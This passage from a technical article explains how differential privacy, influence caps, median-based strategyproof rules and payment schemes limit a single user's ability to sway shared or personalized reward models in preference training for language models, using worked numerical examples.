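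Personal parameters partly address this problem, because the system can serve members of the minority even if the shared model doesn't represent them. The plain-distance penalty even helps people with very unusual tastes, because it limits the pull between ρ and a user's personal model in both directions. Suppose the pharmacist's ideal is 5 instead of 1 and she reports it honestly. With n = λ = 1, the squared penalty puts her personal model at 2.75 and moves ρ to 0.5. The plain distance puts her model at 4.5 and moves ρ only to 0.056, which is better for both her and the other users.

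But a newcomer who shares the minority's taste starts from a ρ that barely reflects it, and has to rate many answers before their personal model does. Personal heads also can't help with tastes that the shared features don't capture, such as the earlier preference for generic drug names. If only a few users share such a taste, a cap may prevent the network from learning the distinction from their reports. The provider could add people with such tastes to a panel, but only if it already knew about those tastes.

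### From scores to reward models

None of the tests of these caps used a reward model for a language model. Farhadkhani and colleagues trained image classifiers, Allouah and colleagues combined synthetic votes, and Tournesol scores videos. The tests therefore don't show how much a cap would reduce a reward model's accuracy.

The mathematics carries over most directly to a system with frozen features, where only the personal heads and a common head ρ still learn. Suppose the provider uses the plain-distance penalty and adds ‖ρ‖²/(2L) to the loss, as in the regularized median. Each user then pulls ρ with a force of at most λ, and removing one user moves ρ by no more than λL. For a new user, who receives ρ, the score gap between two answers changes by at most

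λL · ‖Δψ‖

where Δψ is again the difference between the answers' features. With λ = 1, L = 0.01 and a Δψ of length 2, one account can change the gap by at most 0.02. If the language model then trains with β = 0.1, this could still raise the short answer's probability from 50% to 55%, so the provider would have to choose L with the second stage of training in mind.

No such formula applies to a feature network that is still being trained, because its loss isn't convex. A provider can limit each user's contribution to every gradient step, as private training does before adding noise, but small changes in the same direction can add up over many steps. Tournesol's cap also applies to each video on a fixed list, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated yet, and a single report can change the scores of any number of them.

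## Hiding any one user's effect with differential privacy

Adding random noise to every capped gradient step can bound one user's effect even while the feature network is still training. This is the user-level differential privacy mentioned earlier. The bound applies to the probability of each possible model, which the pharmacist's reports barely change, rather than to the weights themselves.

Let M be the training procedure, D everyone's reports, and D′ the same dataset with one user's reports replaced by any others. M has (ε, δ) user-level privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outcomes,

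P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

Here e^ε is the largest factor by which one user can change a probability, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, often 10⁻⁵ or less. One version of the earlier spillover definition kept user i in both runs and changed only what she reported. This guarantee covers the same comparison for every user and every possible set of reports.

### A rating, a choice or a whole user

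Many methods for private preference training protect less than a whole user. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect one record, which consists of a prompt, two answers and the choice between them. The limits for single records multiply when several are replaced, so the guarantee is weaker for users who contribute more records. If ε = 0.1, replacing the student's ten records can change the probability of a training result by a factor of up to e^1, or about 2.7, while replacing the pharmacist's ninety can change it by up to e^9, or about 8,100.

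Label privacy protects only the choice. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) justifies this by assuming that the prompts come from a public collection. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption but protects all of one user's choices together.

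Label privacy compares two datasets with the same prompts and answers, so it limits what a user can achieve by choosing dishonestly between given answers. It doesn't limit the effect of the prompts, which users of a chat product write themselves. The hostile user in Hillel and colleagues' experiment used contrived prompts to get false claims into the training data, and only a guarantee that covers those prompts would limit that part of the attack.

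### One private training step

To protect whole users, a provider can change each training step as follows:

1. For each user, add up the gradients of the loss on that user's reports.
2. If the sum is longer than C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Average the clipped gradients over the N users.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every entry of the average.
5. Move the shared weights by η times the result.

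Suppose the pharmacist's 90 reports would change one shared weight by +45 in total and the student's 10 reports would change it by −5. With C = 1, clipping reduces these changes to +1 and −1, so they cancel out even though the pharmacist sent nine times as many reports. Clipping also limits the effect of users with long reward heads, whose reports would otherwise change the shared features more.

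Each user contributes at most C/N to the average. If the pharmacist's reports are replaced by opposite ones, her contribution can change from C/N in one direction to C/N in the other, which shifts the average by 2C/N. The noise has to be large enough to hide a shift of this size at every step. Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, set its standard deviation in proportion to

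C · √(T · log(1/δ)) / (N · ε)

where T is the number of steps. Doubling the number of users halves the noise, and halving ε doubles it.

### Why small shifts can grow during training

Once the pharmacist's reports have moved ω, everyone else's gradients at the next step are different too, so adding up the largest possible shift at each step would not bound the change in the final weights.

A constructed example shows how large this effect can be. A thousand users share one weight w, which starts at 0. The other 999 users each push it by w − w³, which is zero at w = 0 but otherwise drives w towards +1 or −1, whichever is closer. The pharmacist always pushes up or always pushes down, with a force of C = 1. With η = 0.1, switching her direction directly changes each step by only 0.0002, which adds up to 0.03 over 150 steps. Yet w ends near +1 if she pushes up and near −1 if she pushes down,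 a difference of 2. Nearly all of this movement comes from the other users' gradients, which amplify her small first push.

Differential privacy handles this by comparing the two runs one step at a time, starting each step from the same weights ω. The other users' gradients are then the same in both runs. Only the pharmacist's gradient differs, and the noise hides most of that difference. The probability of each possible next ω therefore differs between the runs by at most a factor of e^ε_t, where ε_t is the privacy guarantee for that step.

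The probability of a whole training history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so these factors multiply to e^(ε_1 + … + ε_T). Cho and Sun write that each step's guarantee must hold "for every fixed previous output history". That history includes other users' reactions to earlier changes, so the bound covers them. Adding up the ε_t gives a pessimistic total. With finer accounting, the total grows roughly with √T, so the noise formula contains √T rather than T.

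If the provider in the example adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each average, w ends near +1 in about 52% of runs when the pharmacist pushes it up and 48% when she pushes it down. Her reports, which decided the result without noise, now only slightly change the odds. Under standard accounting for Gaussian noise, the 150 steps together have an ε of about 1 at a δ of two in a million.

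### What each value of ε allows

The next table lists the most that one user can change the probability of an outcome, ignoring δ. For example, the outcome might be that the retrained system gives the student a two-line answer to a particular question about dosage.

| ε | Largest change in a probability | A 1% outcome can rise to | A 50% outcome can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Factor of 1.105 | 1.1% | 55% |
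| 1 | Factor of 2.7 | 2.7% | 82% |
| 3 | Factor of 20 | 20% | 97.5% |
| 8 | Factor of 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.98% |

At ε = 0.1, no outcome's probability changes by more than about 10.5%. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone provides very little protection, since it would allow one user to turn an unlikely outcome into a near certainty. These are worst-case limits, and a user's actual effect can be much smaller, as in the example with 52% and 48%.

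The limit also covers anything the provider later computes from the private model without using the reports again, a property called post-processing. If the limit holds for a reward model, it also holds for a language model trained only to raise the reward model's scores. But if the provider also trains the language model on the same reports, that stage needs its own noise and adds to the total ε.

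Retraining can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the provider retrains four times a year with ε = 1, using the pharmacist's reports each time and starting each run from the previous model. The four values add up, so the last model only has a guarantee of ε = 4, which is a factor of 55. If every run instead starts from a model that her reports never touched, ε = 1 still limits her influence on the latest version. However, an observer who keeps all four versions may learn more about her than from the latest one alone, because privacy leakage adds up across versions.

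### How much a user can gain by misreporting

McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that a user with little effect on an outcome also has little reason to lie about it. Suppose a user rates every possible trained model on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Misreporting helps only if it makes the models she likes more probable. Without δ, the largest possible gain in her expected rating is

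(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

This is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.9993 at ε = 8. *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design*, a 2014 set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, calls a rule approximately dominant-strategy truthful if no participant can gain more than a small fixed amount by misreporting. Private training with a small ε meets this definition, whatever the other users report.

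The argument doesn't depend on why the user prefers one model to another. In a talk on the same work, McSherry (2007) noted that it allows "arbitrary externalities", meaning that users may care about what other people receive. It therefore covers someone who wants to promote a product through other users' answers. It covers groups less well, because F accounts acting together can change a probability by a factor of up to e^(Fε). With ε = 0.1, fifty fake accounts could change it by a factor of up to about 148.

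Personal parameters need a separate argument, since they depend directly on the user's own reports. In the earlier toy model, the pharmacist gained by exaggerating even when the shared value ρ was frozen, so making ρ private would not remove this motive.

The main objection is that the same limit applies to the benefit of telling the truth. At ε = 0.1, the pharmacist can't improve what she gets from the shared model by more than 0.05 by switching from random clicks to careful, honest ratings. If honest rating takes effort or reveals something embarrassing, she may prefer to click at random. Nissim and colleagues made this point in 2012 and gave an example in which misreporting is a participant's best strategy whatever the others do. Differential privacy leaves users little to gain from the shared model by lying, but it doesn't make honesty strictly best. Personalization restores some of the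 pharmacist's reason to be honest, because random clicks would spoil her own reward head.

### Flipping choices before the provider sees them

Noise can also be added before training. In randomized response, the user's device flips each choice with a fixed probability before sending it, so the provider can't tell which choices were flipped. To protect a single choice at ε = 1, the device sends the true choice 73% of the time.

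Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for n comparisons and d reward weights, flipping choices adds an error of order √(d/n)/(e^ε − 1) to the estimated weights. If the provider sees the true choices and adds noise during training, the extra error falls in proportion to 1/(εn). With 100 times as many comparisons, the error from flipping shrinks 10-fold and the error from private training 100-fold.

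Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, express the cost as lost data. After flipping, n comparisons are worth only

n · [(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)]²

For 100,000 comparisons, this is about 21,000 at ε = 1 and 250 at ε = 0.1.

Protecting a whole user this way loses much more of the information in the feedback than protecting a single choice. Zhang and colleagues show that if a user makes m choices, each can have a privacy budget of only ε/m. By Wu and colleagues' formula with ε = 1, a user's only choice counts as 0.21 of an unflipped choice, ten choices count as 0.025 in total, and the pharmacist's ninety count as 0.003. The provider therefore learns less from her the more she rates. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the error also worsens with more choices, growing with √m.

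### Private reward models in experiments

Zhang and colleagues' own method, AUP-RLHF, adds noise during training instead. At each step, it averages each user's gradients and checks whether most of these averages lie close together. If they don't, training stops. Otherwise, the method drops outliers and adds noise in proportion to the spread of the remaining averages. This spread is usually smaller than a fixed cap C.

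With n users, the extra error from privacy is at most of the order of d√d/(√m · nε), so it falls as each user rates more. They also prove that no method can reduce the total error below the order of

d/√(nm) + √d/(√m · nε)

The second term is the cost of privacy, and AUP-RLHF's bound is larger by a factor of d.

This analysis assumes that all users share the same reward weights, in which case their average gradients get closer together as each user gives more ratings. But if the pharmacist and the student want different things, their averages stay apart however many ratings they give, so the method would have to add more noise or stop. It might also drop users with rare tastes as outliers.

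Zhang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, with 2,500 users and 10 ratings each, and on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 ratings each. They trained only the last layer of the reward model. GPT-4 then compared the resulting summaries with those the model wrote before preference training. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of these comparisons, so private preference training made the summaries worse. AUP-RLHF's win rate with Gemma-2-2B rose from 39% at ε = 3 to 63% at ε = 8, but the formal limit on one user's influence at ε = 8 is a factor of nearly 3,000.

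The AUP-RLHF paper reports that its method needs less noise than clipping each user's gradient to a fixed length, which is true in most of its settings. With 50 ratings per user and ε = 3, for example, the noise level is 0.461 compared with 1.182. At ε = 1, however, AUP-RLHF needs slightly more noise (2.429 compared with 2.402).

Cho and Sun reduce the loss in performance by adding noise only when training the reward model, which is a single layer on frozen features. If every answer's feature vector has a length of at most L, the gradient from one comparison can't be longer than 2L, so the provider can cap gradients at 2L without changing any of them. Training the language model directly, as DPO does, provides no such limit, because the gradients contain the derivative of a log probability, which can become arbitrarily large for very unlikely answers.

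After training, the unchanged language model writes several candidate answers and the private reward model picks one. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with Gemma-2B-IT, this method did better than earlier private methods at every ε tested. Cho and Sun's method protects only single records, but averaging each user's gradients before adding noise would keep the limit of 2L for whole users, no matter how much they rate.

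### Publishing shared features and keeping heads personal

Ordinary user-level privacy can't cover the pharmacist's own reward head, which is useful only because it depends on her reports. *Differentially Private Model Personalization* (Jain, Rush and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses joint differential privacy, which requires that everything the other users receive, taken together, barely depends on her data, but lets her own model depend on it freely. This closely matches the definition of spillover, which also leaves out the effect on user i herself.

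Their method alternates between the two parts of the model:

1. The server sends everyone the current shared features.
2. Each user fits a personal head on their own data.
3. The server uses these heads and the users' data to update the shared features, with noise.
4. After the last round, the server publishes the private features, and each user fits a final head that nobody else receives.

Everyone can read the published features and combine them with their own data. The noise affects only the features, so fitting the student's final head to his ten ratings adds no further noise.

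The provider must not use one user's personal head for another user's model outside the private step. If it trained one language model to satisfy everyone's heads, for example, the pharmacist's reports could reach the student through that model without any noise. Designs that sort users into clusters need more noise, because each cluster has fewer users to average over.

Jain and colleagues simulated 50,000 users with 10 examples each, using 50 input numbers and two shared features. At an ε of about 5, their method was nearly as accurate as training without privacy. A single private model for all users remained inaccurate even at higher ε, because no common model could fit such different users.

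With an ε of 5, replacing one user's data can change an outcome's probability by a factor of up to 148. Jain and colleagues also report a finer privacy measure for this setting. By a standard inequality, it implies that the replacement can't change any outcome's probability by more than 34 percentage points. The limit from ε = 5 alone would be almost 99 points. A provider that reports only ε can therefore make its protection against one user's influence look weaker than it is.

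Snedeker and colleagues replace the exact update of the shared features with clipped gradient steps, which suits federated learning. When tastes are spread fairly evenly over the features, this change lowers the error from privacy by a factor of about dk, where d is the number of inputs and k the number of features. Their analysis covers squared error. They name logistic loss, which Bradley-Terry uses, as an open problem. They also give a result for yes-or-no predictions that could cover choices between two answers, but its method must search an enormous set of candidate features, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

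Other work varies what users share. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) separates global from local parameters instead of using shared features. *Share Your Representation Only* (2023) privately trains several layers of shared features, a setup closer to a modern reward model. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023) also combines common and personal parameters, and lets each person compute on their own data without adding noise.

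### Tastes that few users share

Noise makes it hardest to learn features that only a few people need. In Snedeker and colleagues' bound, the error that privacy adds to the shared features is proportional to

d√(kT) / (N · ε · s)

where s measures how well users' heads cover the least common direction of taste. Suppose a fraction q of users, no more than half, cares only about worked examples, and the rest care only about brevity, all with a weight of 1. Then s equals q, and N · s is simply the number of people who care about worked examples. Among a million users, the bound is 500 times larger if 1,000 people share that taste than if 500,000 do, even with the same number of steps. It is an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller.

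A rough calculation suggests how many people a feature needs to stand out from the noise. Suppose that everyone with a certain taste pushes a feature's 4,096 weights in the same direction, at the cap, in every step. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise over all of training is as large as the combined push of about 4,600 such users at ε = 0.1, 540 at ε = 1, and 80 at ε = 8. The total number of users makes no difference, because N divides both the push and the noise. More ratings from the same people don't help either once their gradients have reached the cap.

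Better methods might need fewer people, but the guarantee limits how much a small group can affect what the shared network learns. For example, say ten pharmacists want generic drug names, and the network would have a 1% chance of learning the distinction without their reports. At ε = 0.1, their reports can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. The same limit applies to ten fake accounts.

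## Training rules under which truthful reports are best, and their cost

Clipping, medians and noise limit how much one user's reports can change the shared weights, but a rule that sets such a limit can still let users gain by misreporting. Under a strategyproof rule, misreporting never gets a user a better result than honesty, though the rule may let that user change the weights a great deal.

Suppose everyone receives answers of the same length, on a scale from 0 for long to 1 for short, and the pharmacist's ideal is 0.6. If the provider averages the reports of 1,000 users, the pharmacist can't move the result by more than 0.001, but she can still gain by lying. If the other 999 reports average 0.5, her honest report of 0.6 makes the overall average 0.5001, while a report of 1 makes it 0.5005, which is closer to her ideal.

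If the median is used in the earlier example, where four users report 0 and four report 1, the pharmacist's report decides the result. She has no reason to lie, because an honest report gives her exactly the 0.6 she wants. She also can't gain by lying when someone else's report is the median. If the median is below her ideal, a higher report doesn't change it, and a report below the median can only move it further away.

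Strictly capping each user's influence, as differential privacy does, also keeps the gain from lying small. A strategyproof rule, under which no user gains by lying, can still let one user decide everyone's answers.

### Several users and one policy

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study N users who all get their answers from one policy. User i has a vector of true weights θ_i, no longer than B, on a fixed list of d features φ(x, y). Each user sees n pairs of answers and chooses one from each pair. An honest user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with θ_i, while a dishonest user picks a false vector and chooses as if it were the true one. User i's benefit from a policy π is the average score of its answers under the true weights:

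J_i(π) = E⟨θ_i, φ(x, y)⟩, where π writes the answer y

The training rule is strategyproof if no false vector gives user i a higher expected J_i than the true one, whatever the other users report. It is ε-strategyproof if the gain from lying never exceeds ε. The provider wants the policy that maximizes social welfare, the average J_i over all users.

The weights resemble personal reward heads on frozen features, but the provider uses them only to train a shared policy. Users can't write their own prompts, so the analysis doesn't cover attacks like the one in Hillel and colleagues' experiment.

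### What a single misreport can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that users can manipulate two methods designed for people who disagree. Pessimistic Social Welfare (Zhong and colleagues, 2024) maximizes a cautious estimate of social welfare, and MaxMin-RLHF serves whoever is worst off.

In their examples, the policy can write answer A, with features (0.5, 0.5), or answer B, with features (0.75, 0). If the features are brevity and worked examples, B is shorter and has no worked example. The pharmacist's true weights are (1, 0), but she reports (1, −1), as if she disliked worked examples.

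| Method | Student's weights | Answer if she is honest | Answer if she lies | Her true score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Social Welfare | (0, 1) | A | B | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | (0.5, 0.5) | A | B | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.5 → 0.375 |

Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, the lie lowers A's total score from 1 to 0.5, below B's 0.75. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the same lie makes the pharmacist look like the worst-off user, with a score of 0 from A.

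A third example shows that one user's false report can destroy all of the benefit to the others. Nine users have a weight of 1 on brevity, the student has a weight of 1 on worked examples, and the cap B is 9. Answer A scores 0.99 on brevity and 0 on everything else. Answer B scores 0.1 on worked examples and 0.995 on bullet points, which no user values. The true totals are 8.91 for Answer A and 0.1 for Answer B. If the student reports a weight of 9 on bullet points and 0 on everything else, Answer B's reported total rises to 8.96 and it wins. The student gains 0.1, and the other nine users lose the combined 8.91 they would have received from Answer A.

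The lie works because one report can outweigh nine people's true tastes combined. With a cap of 1, the lie would fail. In a large system with a tight cap, one user can outweigh the others only if their tastes are weak or nearly cancel out. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove damage on this scale for Pessimistic Social Welfare, but not for MaxMin-RLHF.

Ordinary RLHF also gives users a reason to misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that a pooled reward model implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count. Under this voting rule, an answer earns a point for every other answer a voter ranks below it, so a user can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

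### The price of exact strategyproofness

Any strategyproof rule can do badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, its social welfare is at most 1/N of what the best policy would achieve. The proof turns training into an election:

1. Each possible answer gets its own feature, so users' weights can rank the answers in any order. A user gives a weight of 1 to the favourite, just under 1 to the runner-up and almost 0 to the rest.
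2. The reported weights serve as ballots, and the answer that the policy writes is the winner. If the training rule is strategyproof, so is this election.
3. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, a strategyproof election that doesn't use chance and that three or more answers can win must be a dictatorship. It always picks the same voter's favourite.
4. Suppose the pharmacist is the dictator among ten users. The other nine rank her favourite last and her runner-up first. Her favourite wins with a total score of about 1, although the runner-up would have scored almost 10.

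A rule that only chooses between two fixed answers can also be strategyproof, but it does badly when both answers are nearly worthless to everyone.

Adding chance doesn't remove the loss. The provider could pick a user at random and give everyone that user's favourite answer. This rule is strategyproof and limits influence, because with ten users, each decides the result only one time in ten. But if the ten have different favourites and the same runner-up, the total is again about 1, when choosing the runner-up would have given almost 10.

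These are worst cases. If all ten users had the same favourite, even a dictatorship would lose nothing.

### A median for each feature

To avoid this loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a policy can set its average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if its weight is negative, so only the signs of the weights matter. This assumption rules out the election, where choosing one answer meant giving up all the others. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

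1. For each user, it finds the weights that make that user's recorded choices most probable, called the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).
2. It draws a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the user reported.
3. It takes the median weight of each feature across users, for every combination of weights from these regions.
4. It chooses the policy that scores best under the least favourable of these medians.

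Suppose the pharmacist's weights on brevity and worked examples are (2, −1), the student's are (−1, 2) and a third user's are (0.5, 0.5). Both medians are 0.5, so the policy is trained to give short answers with examples. If the pharmacist exaggerates and reports (10, −10), the medians don't change. The average weight on examples would fall from 0.5 to −2.5, and a policy based on averages would leave out the examples.

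If the provider knew the reported weights exactly, the algorithm would be exactly strategyproof. Because it has to estimate them, user i may gain up to the order of

κ_i · √(d/n)

where κ_i is larger when the user's comparisons cover less of what a policy might write. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons. With the student's ten ratings and eight features, √(d/n) is already about 0.9, so the guarantee means little for him.

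The independence assumption often fails for text. For example, an answer can't be as short as possible and also contain a full worked example. Suppose the only choices are again A, with (0.5, 0.5), and B, with (0.75, 0), and the true weights are (3, 1) for the pharmacist and (1, 0) and (1, 2) for the other two users. If all three report truthfully, the medians are (1, 1) and A wins. If the pharmacist instead reports (3, 0), the medians become (1, 0) and B wins. Her score rises from 2 to 2.25, while the total for all three users falls from 4 to 3.75.

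For honest users, the loss of social welfare is at most of the order of

√(d/N) + N · √(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. Under the independence assumption, the bound still holds if users exaggerate without changing any signs. However, when the number of users doubles, each has to supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The bound is therefore weakest for a chat product with many users who rarely rate.

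In the March 2025 version, the proof of the first term relies on a lemma that the median of users' weights approaches their average as more users join, which isn't true when tastes are skewed. If 60% of users have a weight of −1 on worked examples and 40% have a weight of 3, the average is 0.6, but the median in a large population is −1. The policy would leave worked examples out, although including them gives higher social welfare. That version reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how the algorithm performs on real preferences.

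Ordinary RLHF can also be nearly strategyproof without a median. In the earlier toy model, the pharmacist exaggerated by choosing short answers more consistently than she really preferred them. If everybody always chose their favourite, nobody could exaggerate in this way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that RLHF then becomes a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. The difference from this rule shrinks exponentially as users become more decisive, but real users often waver between similar answers.

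### Charging users for their effect on others

Park and colleagues use payments to make honest reporting the best choice for users. In this part of their work, users state a probability for each answer, such as 0.7 for the short one and 0.3 for the long one, instead of picking one. For each question, the provider combines these probabilities into one distribution and draws the winning answer from it. The provider then trains a single language model on the results with DPO.

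One way to combine users' stated probabilities is to take the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescale these values to add up to 1. Suppose one user honestly states (0.6, 0.4) for two answers and all the others state (0.2, 0.8). The lowest values are 0.2 and 0.4, so the result is (1/3, 2/3). If the first user instead states (13/15, 2/15), the lowest values are 0.2 and 2/15, and the result is (0.6, 0.4). This is the first user's true opinion, and the result is the same however many others disagree.

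To prevent this, the provider chooses the distribution q with the smallest total distance d to all the statements P_i. Each user then pays

c_i = Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, q) − min over q′ of Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, q′)

The first sum is the other users' distance from the actual result, and the second is the smallest distance they could have had without user i. The payment is therefore the harm that user i does to the others. Park and colleagues take this idea from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism in auction theory.

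User i wants to minimize the distance between her true opinion and q, plus her payment. Her report can't change the second sum, so she wants to minimize the total distance of all users from q, with her true opinion in place of her report. If she is honest, the provider minimizes exactly this total, so honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it's best whatever the others report.

For example, let d be the squared difference between the probabilities for the short answer. The pharmacist's true value is 0.7, and two other users state 0.1.

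| She states | Result | Her squared distance | Her payment | Her total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 (true) | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Without the payment, she would state 1.0.

The rule assumes that users measure money and distance on the same scale, and the provider has to know the exchange rate between the two. The payment is never negative, so users would pay to rate answers. The payments of the federated clients in an earlier section, by contrast, added up to zero. The amounts would be tiny in a large system. If there were a million users and everyone except the pharmacist stated 0.1, the pharmacist would pay about 0.36 millionths of a unit.

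She could also get around the rule with a second account. If both accounts state 0.7, the result moves to 0.4, which is better for her, and the two payments add up to 0.06, which is less than she paid with one account. Her total cost falls from 0.24 to 0.15.

Even without fake accounts, the guarantee covers each question separately, so it doesn't cover a user who lies about one question to change what the trained model writes in reply to another.

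Park and colleagues think payments are especially reasonable where a single reward model is mandatory, for example under government regulation. They suggest that an agency could use taxes and a company could adjust what it pays its raters. They don't apply the payments to their personalized reward models. Other payment methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, reward people for honest opinions that nobody can check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions the Bayesian truth serum as a precursor.

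### A separate policy for each user

The N-fold loss applies to a single policy shared by all users. A narrow search of preprints from October 2025 onwards found no analysis of strategyproof training for separate policies on a shared backbone, but existing proofs suggest what would change with separate policies.

If users care only about their own answers, giving each user a separate policy can remove the conflict. In the election with ten favourites and one runner-up, each user would receive their own favourite, for a total of 10, slightly more than the best common policy could achieve. If the provider also freezes the backbone and doesn't pull the heads toward a shared value, each user's policy depends only on that user's reports, and users gain nothing by lying.

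Training the backbone on everyone's reports means that users again share one decision. Suppose the shared network can learn only one of several candidate features, and users' weights on these features follow the same pattern as in the election. Each user has a personal head, but it can use only that feature. If the provider always fits the heads as well as possible, choosing the feature is another election, and the same proof applies. A strategyproof rule would let one user choose the feature, for a total of about 1 when almost 10 was possible.

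If the network can represent every feature that users want, they have nothing to vote on. Real backbones can represent many features, so the loss is probably much smaller than N-fold, but no theorem covers the cases in between.

Payments could in principle deal with the remaining conflict. Under Park and colleagues' formula, each user would pay according to how much their reports worsen the shared features' fit to everyone else's reports. To calculate this exactly, the provider would have to retrain the model once for each user, leaving out that user's reports. The payments also guarantee honesty only if the provider finds the best possible fit, which training a deep network doesn't ensure.

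Separate policies don't remove the incentive to lie for users who want to change other people's answers. Suppose a false report by the pharmacist would change the student's answers at all. A user with her tastes would gain by lying if she preferred the changed answers for him and cared more about his answers than her own. If users can have any wishes about what others receive, a rule that asks them only about their own tastes is strategyproof only if it has no spillover.

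Such users gain little from lying only if they have little influence on others, so the provider has to limit that influence. Freezing the shared weights removes this motive to lie, and private training with a small ε reduces it.
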